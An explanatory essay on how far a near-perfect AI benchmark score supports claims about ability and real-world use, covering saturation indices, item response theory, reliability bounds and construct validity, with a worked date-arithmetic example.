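# What a near-perfect benchmark score does and does not show about an AI model

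## What is a benchmark score evidence of?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items together with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Computer buyers were already using benchmarks in the 1960s, when they ran standard programs on several machines to decide which one to purchase. In the 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, applied the idea to speech recognition and machine translation. Competing teams got the same training data, and a referee scored their systems on data the teams had not seen. Developers now routinely report benchmark scores when they launch a language model. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that companies use the scores in marketing, and that the EU's AI Act makes them a factor in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

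Freiesleben and Zezulka note in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Few people would conclude from this score that such a system can read a letter. But when a test is named after a broader ability, such as "reasoning" or "language understanding", readers are much quicker to take a high score as proof of that ability.

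### Items, scoring rule and harness

A benchmark's items and scoring rule produce a score only when someone runs the model. The prompts, tools and software used to run it make up the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the software that hands out tasks and grades the results from the software that lets a model act by passing it inputs and carrying out its tool calls. Anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and the second kind of software together. A model that has to count days in running text may get a sum wrong that it always gets right when the harness includes a calculator.

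The scoring rule can also give the wrong result. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it used a loophole in the booking policy to find the customer a better solution than the test's writers had foreseen.

Test items can come from real use or from a generator. SWE-bench Verified is a natural benchmark, built from problem reports on popular Python software. A model passes an item if its fix makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. The items of a synthetic benchmark come from a program, a template or another model. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 such programs, each with a checker that marks the answers. They cover areas including algebra, logic, graph problems and games.

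Developers like synthetic tests because they are cheap. Human experts charge for writing questions and can write only so many, while a short program can generate as many as needed and check the answers automatically. *ReSyn* (2026) points out that one checker can serve for every item a program makes, even for puzzles with several valid solutions. Developers can also make the items harder by changing the program's settings, for example by adding nodes to a graph or choosing longer words to spell backwards. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) did this with tasks that people find easy but tedious, and the leading models of the time failed at high enough settings.

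A near-perfect score applies only to the difficulty settings used in the test. When Stojanovski and colleagues moved OpenAI's o3-mini from easy to hard settings of the same task generators, its accuracy on code tasks fell by 71.9%. Newer models will do better at the same settings than o3-mini, which dates from early 2025, but a reader still learns very little from a score of 99% without knowing the setting.

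Cheap marking has a cost of its own. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Best Practice* (2026), warns that the decision to automate pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score, and so towards stand-ins for what they really wanted to know. (The network joins ten members, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.)

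The owners of a private benchmark withhold its items from the public and, as far as they can, from model developers to prevent contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. NIST, the US standards agency, has started a testing programme that uses blind data models cannot have been exposed to beforehand, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Another defence against contamination is to generate new items. *ArgGYM* (2026), a test of reasoning from rules that admit exceptions, has 1,440 fixed items, but the programs that generate them are public, so anyone can produce more.

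Newly generated items keep a model from relying on memorized answers, but it can still learn a strategy for one type of item. *BeyondBench* (2025), which generates new problems, doesn't try to prevent this and treats a strategy learned from similar problems as genuine learning. That seems reasonable if the aim is to test whether a model can solve problems of that type, but it is less helpful for finding out about anything else.

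### Four claims from one score

Take an invented example. A company writes a program that generates questions in date arithmetic. The program picks a starting date between 2000 and 2030 and a number of days up to 365, puts them into the sentence "What date is N days after D?", and works out the answer from a calendar. The company makes 500 questions, keeps them secret and runs a model on them. The model gets 495 right, which is 99%. People might use that score to support any of four claims:

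1. The model solved these items. It answered 495 of these 500 questions correctly.
2. It would solve other items of the same kind. It would get about 99% of fresh questions from the same program.
3. It has the named ability. It can reason about dates.
4. It will do well in real use. A law office can rely on it for filing deadlines.

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe much the same progression from weaker to stronger claims and formalize it as M(F) ∧ A → I. The measured scores M of some set of models F, together with assumptions A, entail an inference I. The scores are the same at every step, so stronger claims require stronger assumptions, and those assumptions need evidence.

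The claim that the model solved these 500 items requires little support beyond a correct answer key and a test harness that ran as intended. A few repeat runs help, because a model's answers vary between runs.

Ordinary sampling statistics are mostly enough to estimate a model's accuracy on fresh questions from the same program. Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for this are that the model is independent of the test items, that the items are independent draws from one source, and that there are enough of them. If the date test meets these conditions, a score of 495 out of 500 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 97.7% to 99.6%. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 calls accuracy on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy, and two models may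 differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The same claim is harder to support for natural items, because no program generated them. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study that rebuilt ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, by following the original collection procedure. Models that did well on the old photographs did about 11 to 14% worse on the new ones.

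A near-perfect score on the date test is weak evidence of the ability the test is named for. The program only prints questions about dates between 2000 and 2030, when every fourth year is a leap year. A model that has learned only that rule will get the leap years right on every question. But if it is asked for the date ten days after 25 February 2100, it will answer 6 March. The correct answer is 7 March, because 2100 is not a leap year. More questions from the same program would not expose this mistake.

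*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) connects this difficulty with a riddle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which the same observations fit several descriptions that disagree only about unexamined cases. Here, "can reason about dates" and "can add days to a date in one fixed English sentence, for years from 2000 to 2030" fit the 495 right answers equally well. To choose between them, an evaluator needs different questions, such as ones about working days, time zones, or the last Friday before a holiday.

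The evaluator also needs some account of what reasoning about dates includes. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2025) criticize the habit of presenting scores as direct measurements. They argue that anyone who reads a score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what being capable at the task means. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports such a reading.

In the law office, the starting date for a deadline sits in an email attachment, the court's rules skip public holidays, and a clerk glances over the result. An answer one day late can lose the case, while an answer one day early does almost no harm, but the benchmark counts each as one error. Reynolds suggests comparing test and use on five points: the object under evaluation, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome on record and the period. The law office differs from the date test on all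 five. Even the object changes, from a bare model to a product with document search, its own instructions and a clerk. For this reason, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) treats the system that users meet as a separate thing to test, and warns that strong leaderboard results do not guarantee that either the model or the system is fit for deployment.

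We also cannot estimate how well a whole task is done by multiplying the scores for each step. Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90% of legal test questions correctly, and lawyers who catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts written by a research tool. Both figures could be true even if a fifth of the finished memos omitted the precedent that decides the matter. The test supplied the relevant materials, so it didn't measure whether the model could find the right case, and the lawyers were looking for invented citations, not missing ones.

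The law office could instead run the finished system on its own past files and count the wrong deadlines. The result would support a claim about use in that office, but it would not settle whether the model "can reason about dates". Reynolds thinks such direct evidence is often preferable to a long inference from a benchmark.

### What a model can do and what it does

Some evaluators want to know the best a model can do, and others want to know what it usually does. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. To find out what a model can do, evaluators adjust prompts and settings, a process known as capability elicitation. On the date test, they might discover that the model does best when prompted to count month by month, an instruction that a tired paralegal won't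 include.

Which figure is appropriate depends on its use. A government worried about misuse has reason to ask for the model's best performance, while a customer needs to know its usual performance. The International Network warns of errors in both directions. Evaluators who prompt badly will underrate the model, and those who tune their prompts on the same items they use for the reported score will overrate it.

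A score also depends on how evaluators count repeated attempts. Pass@k counts an item as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k requires all k to succeed. If a model has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on each attempt, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%. So a model that is wrong a quarter of the time can still get a near-perfect pass@3 score. Anthropic recommends pass^k for products whose customers expect the right result every time.

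### Breadth and deployment

People who quote a near-perfect score tend to treat two inferences as one. The first is from a narrow test to broad capability, the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including untested ones. The second is from a test to deployed behaviour, what the model does with real users, tools and stakes. Either inference can fail while the other holds. A spreadsheet's date function has no broad capability, yet offices depend on it every day. A model with very broad capability will still serve a law office badly if the product around it opens the wrong attachment. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

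Raji, Bender and colleagues first set out the worry about breadth in full in 2021, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. He walks through "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", then opens a door labeled "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark of "general" vision or language understanding is like this museum, because it is supposed to cover everything in its domain but contains only a limited selection.

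Their argument starts from DARPA's early tests. Each represented a specific job, such as turning speech into text, so one could check how well the test matched the job. "General language understanding" is not a specific job, so there is nothing to check a test against, and people choose tasks for convenience. GLUE, a well-known set of English-language tests, began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of its creators' colleagues. The creators then filtered these by criteria such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. The data also come from a narrow range of places. In one version of ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% from China.

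Raji and colleagues also object to treating benchmark results as evidence of general ability. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and that this "marks an important milestone toward general AI". SuperGLUE consisted of eight tasks, all in English. Adding a ninth would not have met the objection, since Raji and colleagues think that no set of tasks, however large, can represent general ability. They would still use benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, but would examine broader abilities by other means, such as audits, adversarial tests and close study of a system's errors.

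A pollster can learn about millions of voters from a thousand of them, given a list of voters to draw from. So a benchmark's finite size can't fully explain why a high score doesn't establish language understanding. The bigger problem is that nobody has a list of everything language understanding includes from which to draw the test questions.

ImageNet has also held up better than the comparison with Grover's museum suggests. In the studies that Freiesleben and Zezulka review, accuracy dropped sharply when models were tested on new collections of images, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. Engineers could still use an arbitrary selection of pictures to tell which of two methods classified images better. This limits Raji and colleagues' case, but it does little to support a score of 99%, because people usually quote such a score as an absolute level of accuracy, and those levels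 did not carry over to new images. Once the best models all score near the top, which is known as saturation, the benchmark no longer ranks them either.

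## What is lost when a benchmark saturates?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and the best score is near the highest that any model could get. If the scores bunch together well below that ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated.

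Stagnation can end when model design advances. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the example of the first ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles on which models clustered below the ceiling until such an advance. Saturation can't end this way, because once a model scores 99%, its successors have almost nothing left to gain.

### An index of saturation

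To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores on a benchmark's leaderboard. Let s₁ be the best score and s₅ the fifth best, both as fractions, and let m be the number of items that the calculation counts. Then:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference, roughly how far apart two equally good models would score by chance. R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by SE. S, the saturation index, equals 1 when those two scores are the same and falls towards 0 as R grows. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

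In the index, m is the square root of n, the number of items in the test, rather than n itself, which one would expect. This keeps the size of the test from dominating the result. The choice greatly affects the index. If the best model gets 98% and the fifth gets 96% on 400 items, then with m = 20, SE is about 5.4 percentage points, R is 0.37 and the index is 0.87, which is high. With m = 400, SE is 1.2 points, R is 1.66 and the index is 0.06, which is low.

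In general, replacing √n with n raises the index to the power √n, so here it becomes 0.87 to the power 20. The table shows the results for five benchmarks whose details Akhtar and colleagues publish.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index with m = √n | Index with m = n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench (regularly updated questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
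| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Only LiveBench still reaches 0.7 with the full item count, and its top models scored about 79%. By the definition above, LiveBench had stagnated. The index can't detect this because Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of a separate estimate of the ceiling.

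Their main result is that 29 of 60 text benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. If a benchmark has a dozen or more items and an index below 0.9, using the full item count would lower the index below 0.7, so the count of 29 would drop to 14 at most. The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends on both these leaderboards and this choice of m. It also depends on when the scores were collected. The top five on MATH-500, for example, were models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4.

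Some reduction in n is reasonable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) discusses reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so 400 such questions provide less information than 400 independent ones. But taking the square root of n counts 400 questions as 20 and 10,000 as 100, whatever the questions are like, and Akhtar and colleagues don't derive the square root from any measured noise.

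The formula also treats the two models as if they had taken separate tests, but they answered the same questions. In the example, the higher-scoring model made 8 mistakes and the other made 16. If the 16 include all of the 8, the higher-scoring model won on eight items and lost on none, which would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. If the mistakes don't overlap at all, it won on 16 items and lost on eight, which would happen by luck about 15% of the time. A reader who sees only total scores on a leaderboard can't tell these cases apart.

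### Age, size and secrecy

Akhtar and colleagues also found that 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years had an index of 0.7 or more, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when they analysed many features together, age and test size were most consistently linked to the index. They suggest that developers gradually optimize models for a fixed target, though they accept that their data can't establish the cause.

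Larger tests had lower indices, partly because the formula depends on the number of items. With scores of 98% and 96%, the index is 0.93 on 100 items and 0.50 on 10,000. More items do help separate models, so the advice to build larger tests is sound, but the correlation between test size and index is not independent evidence for it.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between 56 public benchmarks and 4 private ones, and they conclude that hiding the test data has no protective effect. Four private benchmarks are too few to support that conclusion. Even if none of the four had reached 0.7, the best possible result for secrecy, four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would do as well about 6% of the time. And if secrecy halved the risk of saturation, from 50% to 25%, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least two of the four had saturated. The study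 didn't detect a benefit, but it could easily have missed one. Private tests may well saturate too, since developers can learn what a test rewards without seeing its items, but showing that would take other evidence.

Fully synthetic benchmarks have had low saturation so far, but they are recent, so nobody can yet say whether generated items delay saturation or the benchmarks are too new to have saturated. Akhtar and colleagues compared 14 benchmarks built from templates with 46 others and found no significant difference in saturation.

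### Why easy items give little information

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, explains what happens near the ceiling. It gives each item a curve that relates a test-taker's ability to the chance of a right answer. In a common version the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

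An item is informative about ability if the expected result changes a lot with ability and varies little by luck. Formally, its information is the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of the result. The slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so the information is

I = a²P(1 − P)

which is the formula in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). For an item that a model solves half the time, I is 0.25a². For one it solves 98% of the time, I is 0.0196a², about 13 times less. At 99.9% it is about 250 times less.

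A score of 98% has a smaller margin of error than a score of 50%, but a given improvement in ability also changes it much less. On 400 items, the standard error is 0.7 points at 98% and 2.5 points at 50%. With a = 1, an improvement that would lift one model from 50% to 62% would lift another from 98% to only 98.8%, which is about three more right answers out of 400.

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) sets out that information adds up across items, and that the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. So if a model has a 98% chance of answering each item correctly, evaluators need about 13 times as many items to measure its ability as precisely as they could with equally discriminating items it has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

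Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* found that on three safety benchmarks, the vast majority of items gave very little information about a model of middling ability, while a few highly discriminating items gave most of it. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses such differences to choose items whose difficulty is close to the tested model's ability. This makes testing more efficient, but it doesn't help if a benchmark has no items hard enough for the best models.

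The simple curve rises to 100%, which is too high if an item is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) therefore gives each item its own upper limit, and the item's information falls toward zero as P approaches that limit. It also measures an item's headroom, the slope of its curve at the ability of the best model so far. If the slope is steep, a better model would still do noticeably better on the item.

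These calculations depend on uncertain estimates of item difficulty. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that the share of items that gave almost no information was largest for the weakest and strongest models, but that this loss of information came partly from treating the estimated difficulties as exact. Averaging over the uncertainty largely avoided it. The factor of 13 assumes that an item's curve is known, so it is only a rough guide for real items.

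### What a perfect score leaves open

Researchers often retire a benchmark when models reach 90 to 95%, because they believe the remaining errors are in the answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this on fifteen older benchmarks. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because they were badly written. The average number of errors per model then fell from 10.1 to 5.2.

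So about half of the errors came from flaws in the benchmark, and the rest were the models' own mistakes. The models dated from January 2025, and current ones will make fewer such mistakes. Even within the study, the more capable models tended to be more reliable. But a reader who dismissed the last few per cent as noise would have missed real failures on school arithmetic.

Suppose the answer key has no errors and a model answers every item correctly. The usual formula for the standard error of a score p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is 1. Bowyer and colleagues point out that this wrongly implies the model is certain never to fail. They recommend other intervals, including a Bayesian one, that have a width above zero even for a perfect score.

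We can estimate a limit on a model's failure rate by asking how unreliable it could be and still pass. A model that fails each item independently at a rate f gets all 500 items right with probability (1 − f)⁵⁰⁰, which is about 5% when f = 0.6%. So if the model in the date example had answered all 500 questions correctly, the company could say with 95% confidence only that it fails on less than about 0.6% of such questions. A firm that used it for 10,000 similar calculations a year might still get 60 wrong dates.

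For some uses that is far too many. A system that is 99.9% reliable fails 1,000 times in a million, and one that is 99.999% reliable fails ten times. To show 99.999% reliability in the same way, an evaluator would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million trials.

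Researchers took nine question templates based on GSM8K and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. They ran three small models on these versions, taking each model's majority answer over repeated attempts. On one template, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of versions and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%, about 2.4 times as many. At those rates, if both models were tested on the same random sample of 500 versions of that template, both would get a perfect score about two times in three.

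The failures also followed patterns. On a template about how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the blue fraction was 2/7. In one, the model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Kim and colleagues used such patterns to sample more heavily from inputs likely to fail, then corrected for the uneven sampling. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer trials for the same precision, but the gain was usually much smaller, and the method helps little when failures are scattered.

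Clustering also matters to users because a failure rate of 0.03% is an average over the evaluator's mix of inputs. Users will see a much higher rate if their work keeps producing the troublesome number, and almost no failures if it never involves it.

Small failure rates also matter more when a task has many steps. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task, then its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. With p = 0.99 and t = 100, that is about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to calculate the task length at which the chance of success falls to one half. That length is ln(0.5)/ln(p), or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. On a single-step benchmark, the 99.9% model would score less than one point higher than the 99% model, but it could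 complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Real models do both better and worse than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later on. The steps were therefore not independent, and the formula would have overestimated how many runs stayed free of mistakes.

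Models that reason at length before answering didn't have this problem. GPT-5, released in 2025, could carry out more than 2,100 steps of the task in a single turn, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. A model that checks its work and fixes its mistakes can also do better than pᵗ. The 37% figure is best read as a warning about how much a 99% score leaves undecided, rather than a forecast for any particular system.

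### When saturation means mastery

Akhtar and colleagues don't regard saturation as bad in itself. If a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, top models may cluster near the maximum score because they have mastered the task. The paper also cites parallel work by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who found that results become much less sensitive to small changes in the experiment as models saturate a task.

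A claim of mastery is easiest to defend when the job is narrow. If an office only needs to add 365 days or fewer to dates between 2000 and 2030, the date test covers the whole job. Once a model answers enough questions without error, the office has no reason to look for a harder test. It can keep the old one to check that a new version of the model hasn't got worse.

The index can't show whether a benchmark is in this favorable position, because it uses only scores and item counts. Top scores can also bunch together because of contamination or faulty grading, as OpenAI has reported for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Akhtar and Reuel regard saturation on a test with known validity problems as the worst case, because people may think a question about ability is settled when it isn't. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 40 had documented quality problems, such as contamination, wrong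 answers or ambiguous questions.

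## How can anyone tell whether a test measures the ability it names?

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. They can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they can't check a test of either against the real thing. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to decide what research test makers should do before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl, two psychologists involved in that work, explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) how to defend the claim that a test measures something unobservable.

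They separated construct validation from two easier kinds of validation. An employer who gives applicants a puzzle with blocks may not care about blocks, and only needs the scores to predict good work. A teacher who sets a spelling test cares about spelling itself, and mainly needs to know that the words are a fair sample of the ones pupils should learn. Construct validation is for cases where no outside result or list of tasks fully captures the quality being tested.

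Their example is an imagined test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms, but a researcher who wants to call it a test of proneness to anxiety has to address a rival explanation, that the test measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat when they fail. The researcher therefore looks for cases where the two explanations predict different results. If the test measures anxiety, friends should describe high scorers as tense, and patients with anxiety disorders should score higher than other patients. If it measures ambition, scores should correlate with career aims. In the example, the scores fit the friends' ratings and the diagnoses but are almost unrelated to career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation.

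Cronbach and Meehl called such a web of expected relationships a nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from the network, at least part of which must be tied to observable facts. If two measures don't relate as predicted, the fault may lie in either measure or in the theory that links them. Researchers cite this advice more often than they follow it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few have tested their measures this way, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

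Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) brought the various kinds of validity together under one heading. Messick treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The date test, for example, could be a valid measure of adding days to dates but not of reasoning about dates. Messick names two threats to validity. A test may leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, as the date test leaves out working days, or its scores may depend on something other than that ability, as when poor readers do badly on a science test because the questions are wordy.

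*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these ideas to machine learning. One of its examples is a set of models that US health providers used to pick patients for programmes of extra care. The programmes were meant for people with the greatest needs, but many of the models predicted future costs instead. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs, partly because they had different access to care, so even a model that predicted costs perfectly would not have ranked patients correctly by need. Only 18% of the patients that one model picked were Black.

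*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes four stages in getting from an idea to a number: a background concept, a systematised concept, a measuring instrument and the resulting measurements. For the date test, these would be the loose idea of "reasoning about dates", a written definition of what that includes, the 500 questions with their scoring rule, and the score of 99%. The company in the example skipped the written definition, so there is none to check the questions against.

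### Five kinds of evidence

Following Messick, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend first stating the intended claim, then listing what would have to be true for the score to support it, gathering evidence for and against, and finally narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports. Five kinds of evidence can help.

Evidence about content concerns whether the questions cover the full range of the ability. The makers of the date test could collect a year's date problems from several law offices, sort them into kinds and draw questions from each. Questions borrowed from exams often lack this coverage. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger ones.

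Psychologists gather evidence about the response process, or how a test-taker reached an answer, by asking people to think aloud. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) did something comparable with grid puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 got 74.3% of the grids right, close to the 73% reported for people. The researchers also asked models and people to state their rules, and sorted these into intended rules, correct but unintended rules, and wrong ones. When people got the grid right, 74% of them gave the intended rule and about 3% an unintended one, while most of the remaining responses couldn't be sorted. A model that matched people's score but stated far more unintended rules probably reached that score in a different way. However, the rule a model states may not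 be the one that produced its grid, which weakens this evidence.

Another check is to compare the test with other tests of the same ability, since models that score higher on one should tend to score higher on the others. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings from safety benchmarks assigned to the same concept often agreed only weakly. Even strong agreement would not have proved that the benchmarks measured that concept, because two tests can share a flaw and hardly anyone has validated the benchmarks used as the standard of comparison.

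The law office could check the date test against an outside criterion by running ten models on the test and then on its closed files. If the models with higher test scores also got fewer deadlines wrong in the files, the score would predict something the office cares about. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from accuracy on unseen questions, because the outcome has to be something the measure doesn't already include.

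Such a study is hard to do when scores are near the ceiling, which makes it harder to find out whether a saturated benchmark was any good. If all ten models score between 98.6% and 99.4% on 500 questions, the differences could easily be luck, and the scores vary too little to correlate with the wrong deadlines. Messick lists a narrow range of scores among the reasons testers sometimes have to do without this kind of evidence.

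The remaining kind of evidence concerns the consequences of using the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss WeatherBench, a benchmark for global weather forecasts that a government might use to choose a forecasting model. They argue that this use is justified only if the scores reflect what happens when people act on the forecasts. If the model with the lowest average error misses more floods than its rival, the ranking is wrong for an agency that issues flood warnings. Evidence could come from running the models on past seasons and comparing the warnings each would have led to.

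Some measurement specialists think that including consequences overloads the idea of validity. But Messick counts a bad outcome against a test's validity only if it comes from a flaw in the test, such as failing to cover part of the ability, so a valid test can still lead to a bad policy.

### How much evidence benchmark makers offer

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark papers supply this kind of evidence. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering three from 2018 onward and the other three from 2020. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles, and used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then reviewed these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark, or substantially changed an old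 one, and tested language models on it.

| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |
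| Chose items only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Chose items partly for that reason | 27.0% |

Although 78.2% of the benchmarks defined the ability they test, 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the ability had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. The 53.4% is also a generous count, since it includes papers that only argued for their design, for example by pointing out that the tasks came from real programming work. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

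These percentages are rough. A second expert independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and the average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts were also judging what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never defended its validity. The review covers conference papers, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies build and release themselves.

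Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability precisely, including what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that ability. If answers have to follow a strict format, check separately whether models can produce the format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of the task.
4. When reusing an older dataset, explain its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
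5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and keeping some items back.
6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty, and compare models statistically.
7. Study the errors to see whether they come from lack of the ability or from something else.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability, and compare it with similar tests.

They applied the list to GSM8K and judged it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but noted that its creators had done no error analysis and held out no questions. They also wanted a clearer explanation of how "math problems" relate to "logical reasoning", the broader ability that people infer from the score.

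The list mostly covers how to build and describe a benchmark well. A developer could follow all eight points without checking whether models with higher scores also get better results outside the test, which is what someone choosing a model for a law office most needs to know.

### Exams written for people

Many benchmarks reuse exams that people take, such as school-leaving or medical tests. An exam covers only a tiny part of its subject, but it works for people because their mistakes follow patterns. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs only a question or two to find the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's mistakes may not follow the same patterns, and that if they don't, this reason for trusting the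 exam doesn't apply to the model.

They put the argument formally. An interpretation f of a concept is a rule that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let f* be the correct interpretation and Fₕ the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone S is a minimal set of examples with this property:

if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

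So a person who gets every example in the keystone S right must have the concept. Let Fₗ be the set of interpretations that language models might hold. If Fₗ includes an interpretation that matches the correct one, f*, on every example in S but differs elsewhere, a model can pass the keystone without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages in the Potemkin story, and call each example that the model gets wrong a potemkin.

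They conclude that keystones are valid for models if Fₗ = Fₕ, but the argument only needs every wrong interpretation in Fₗ to fail the keystone. A test-maker can't easily establish even that. The maker of a date test can guess that a person might believe every fourth year is a leap year, and write a question to catch that mistake. But few people would think to write a question to catch the trouble with two-sevenths that Kim and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b.

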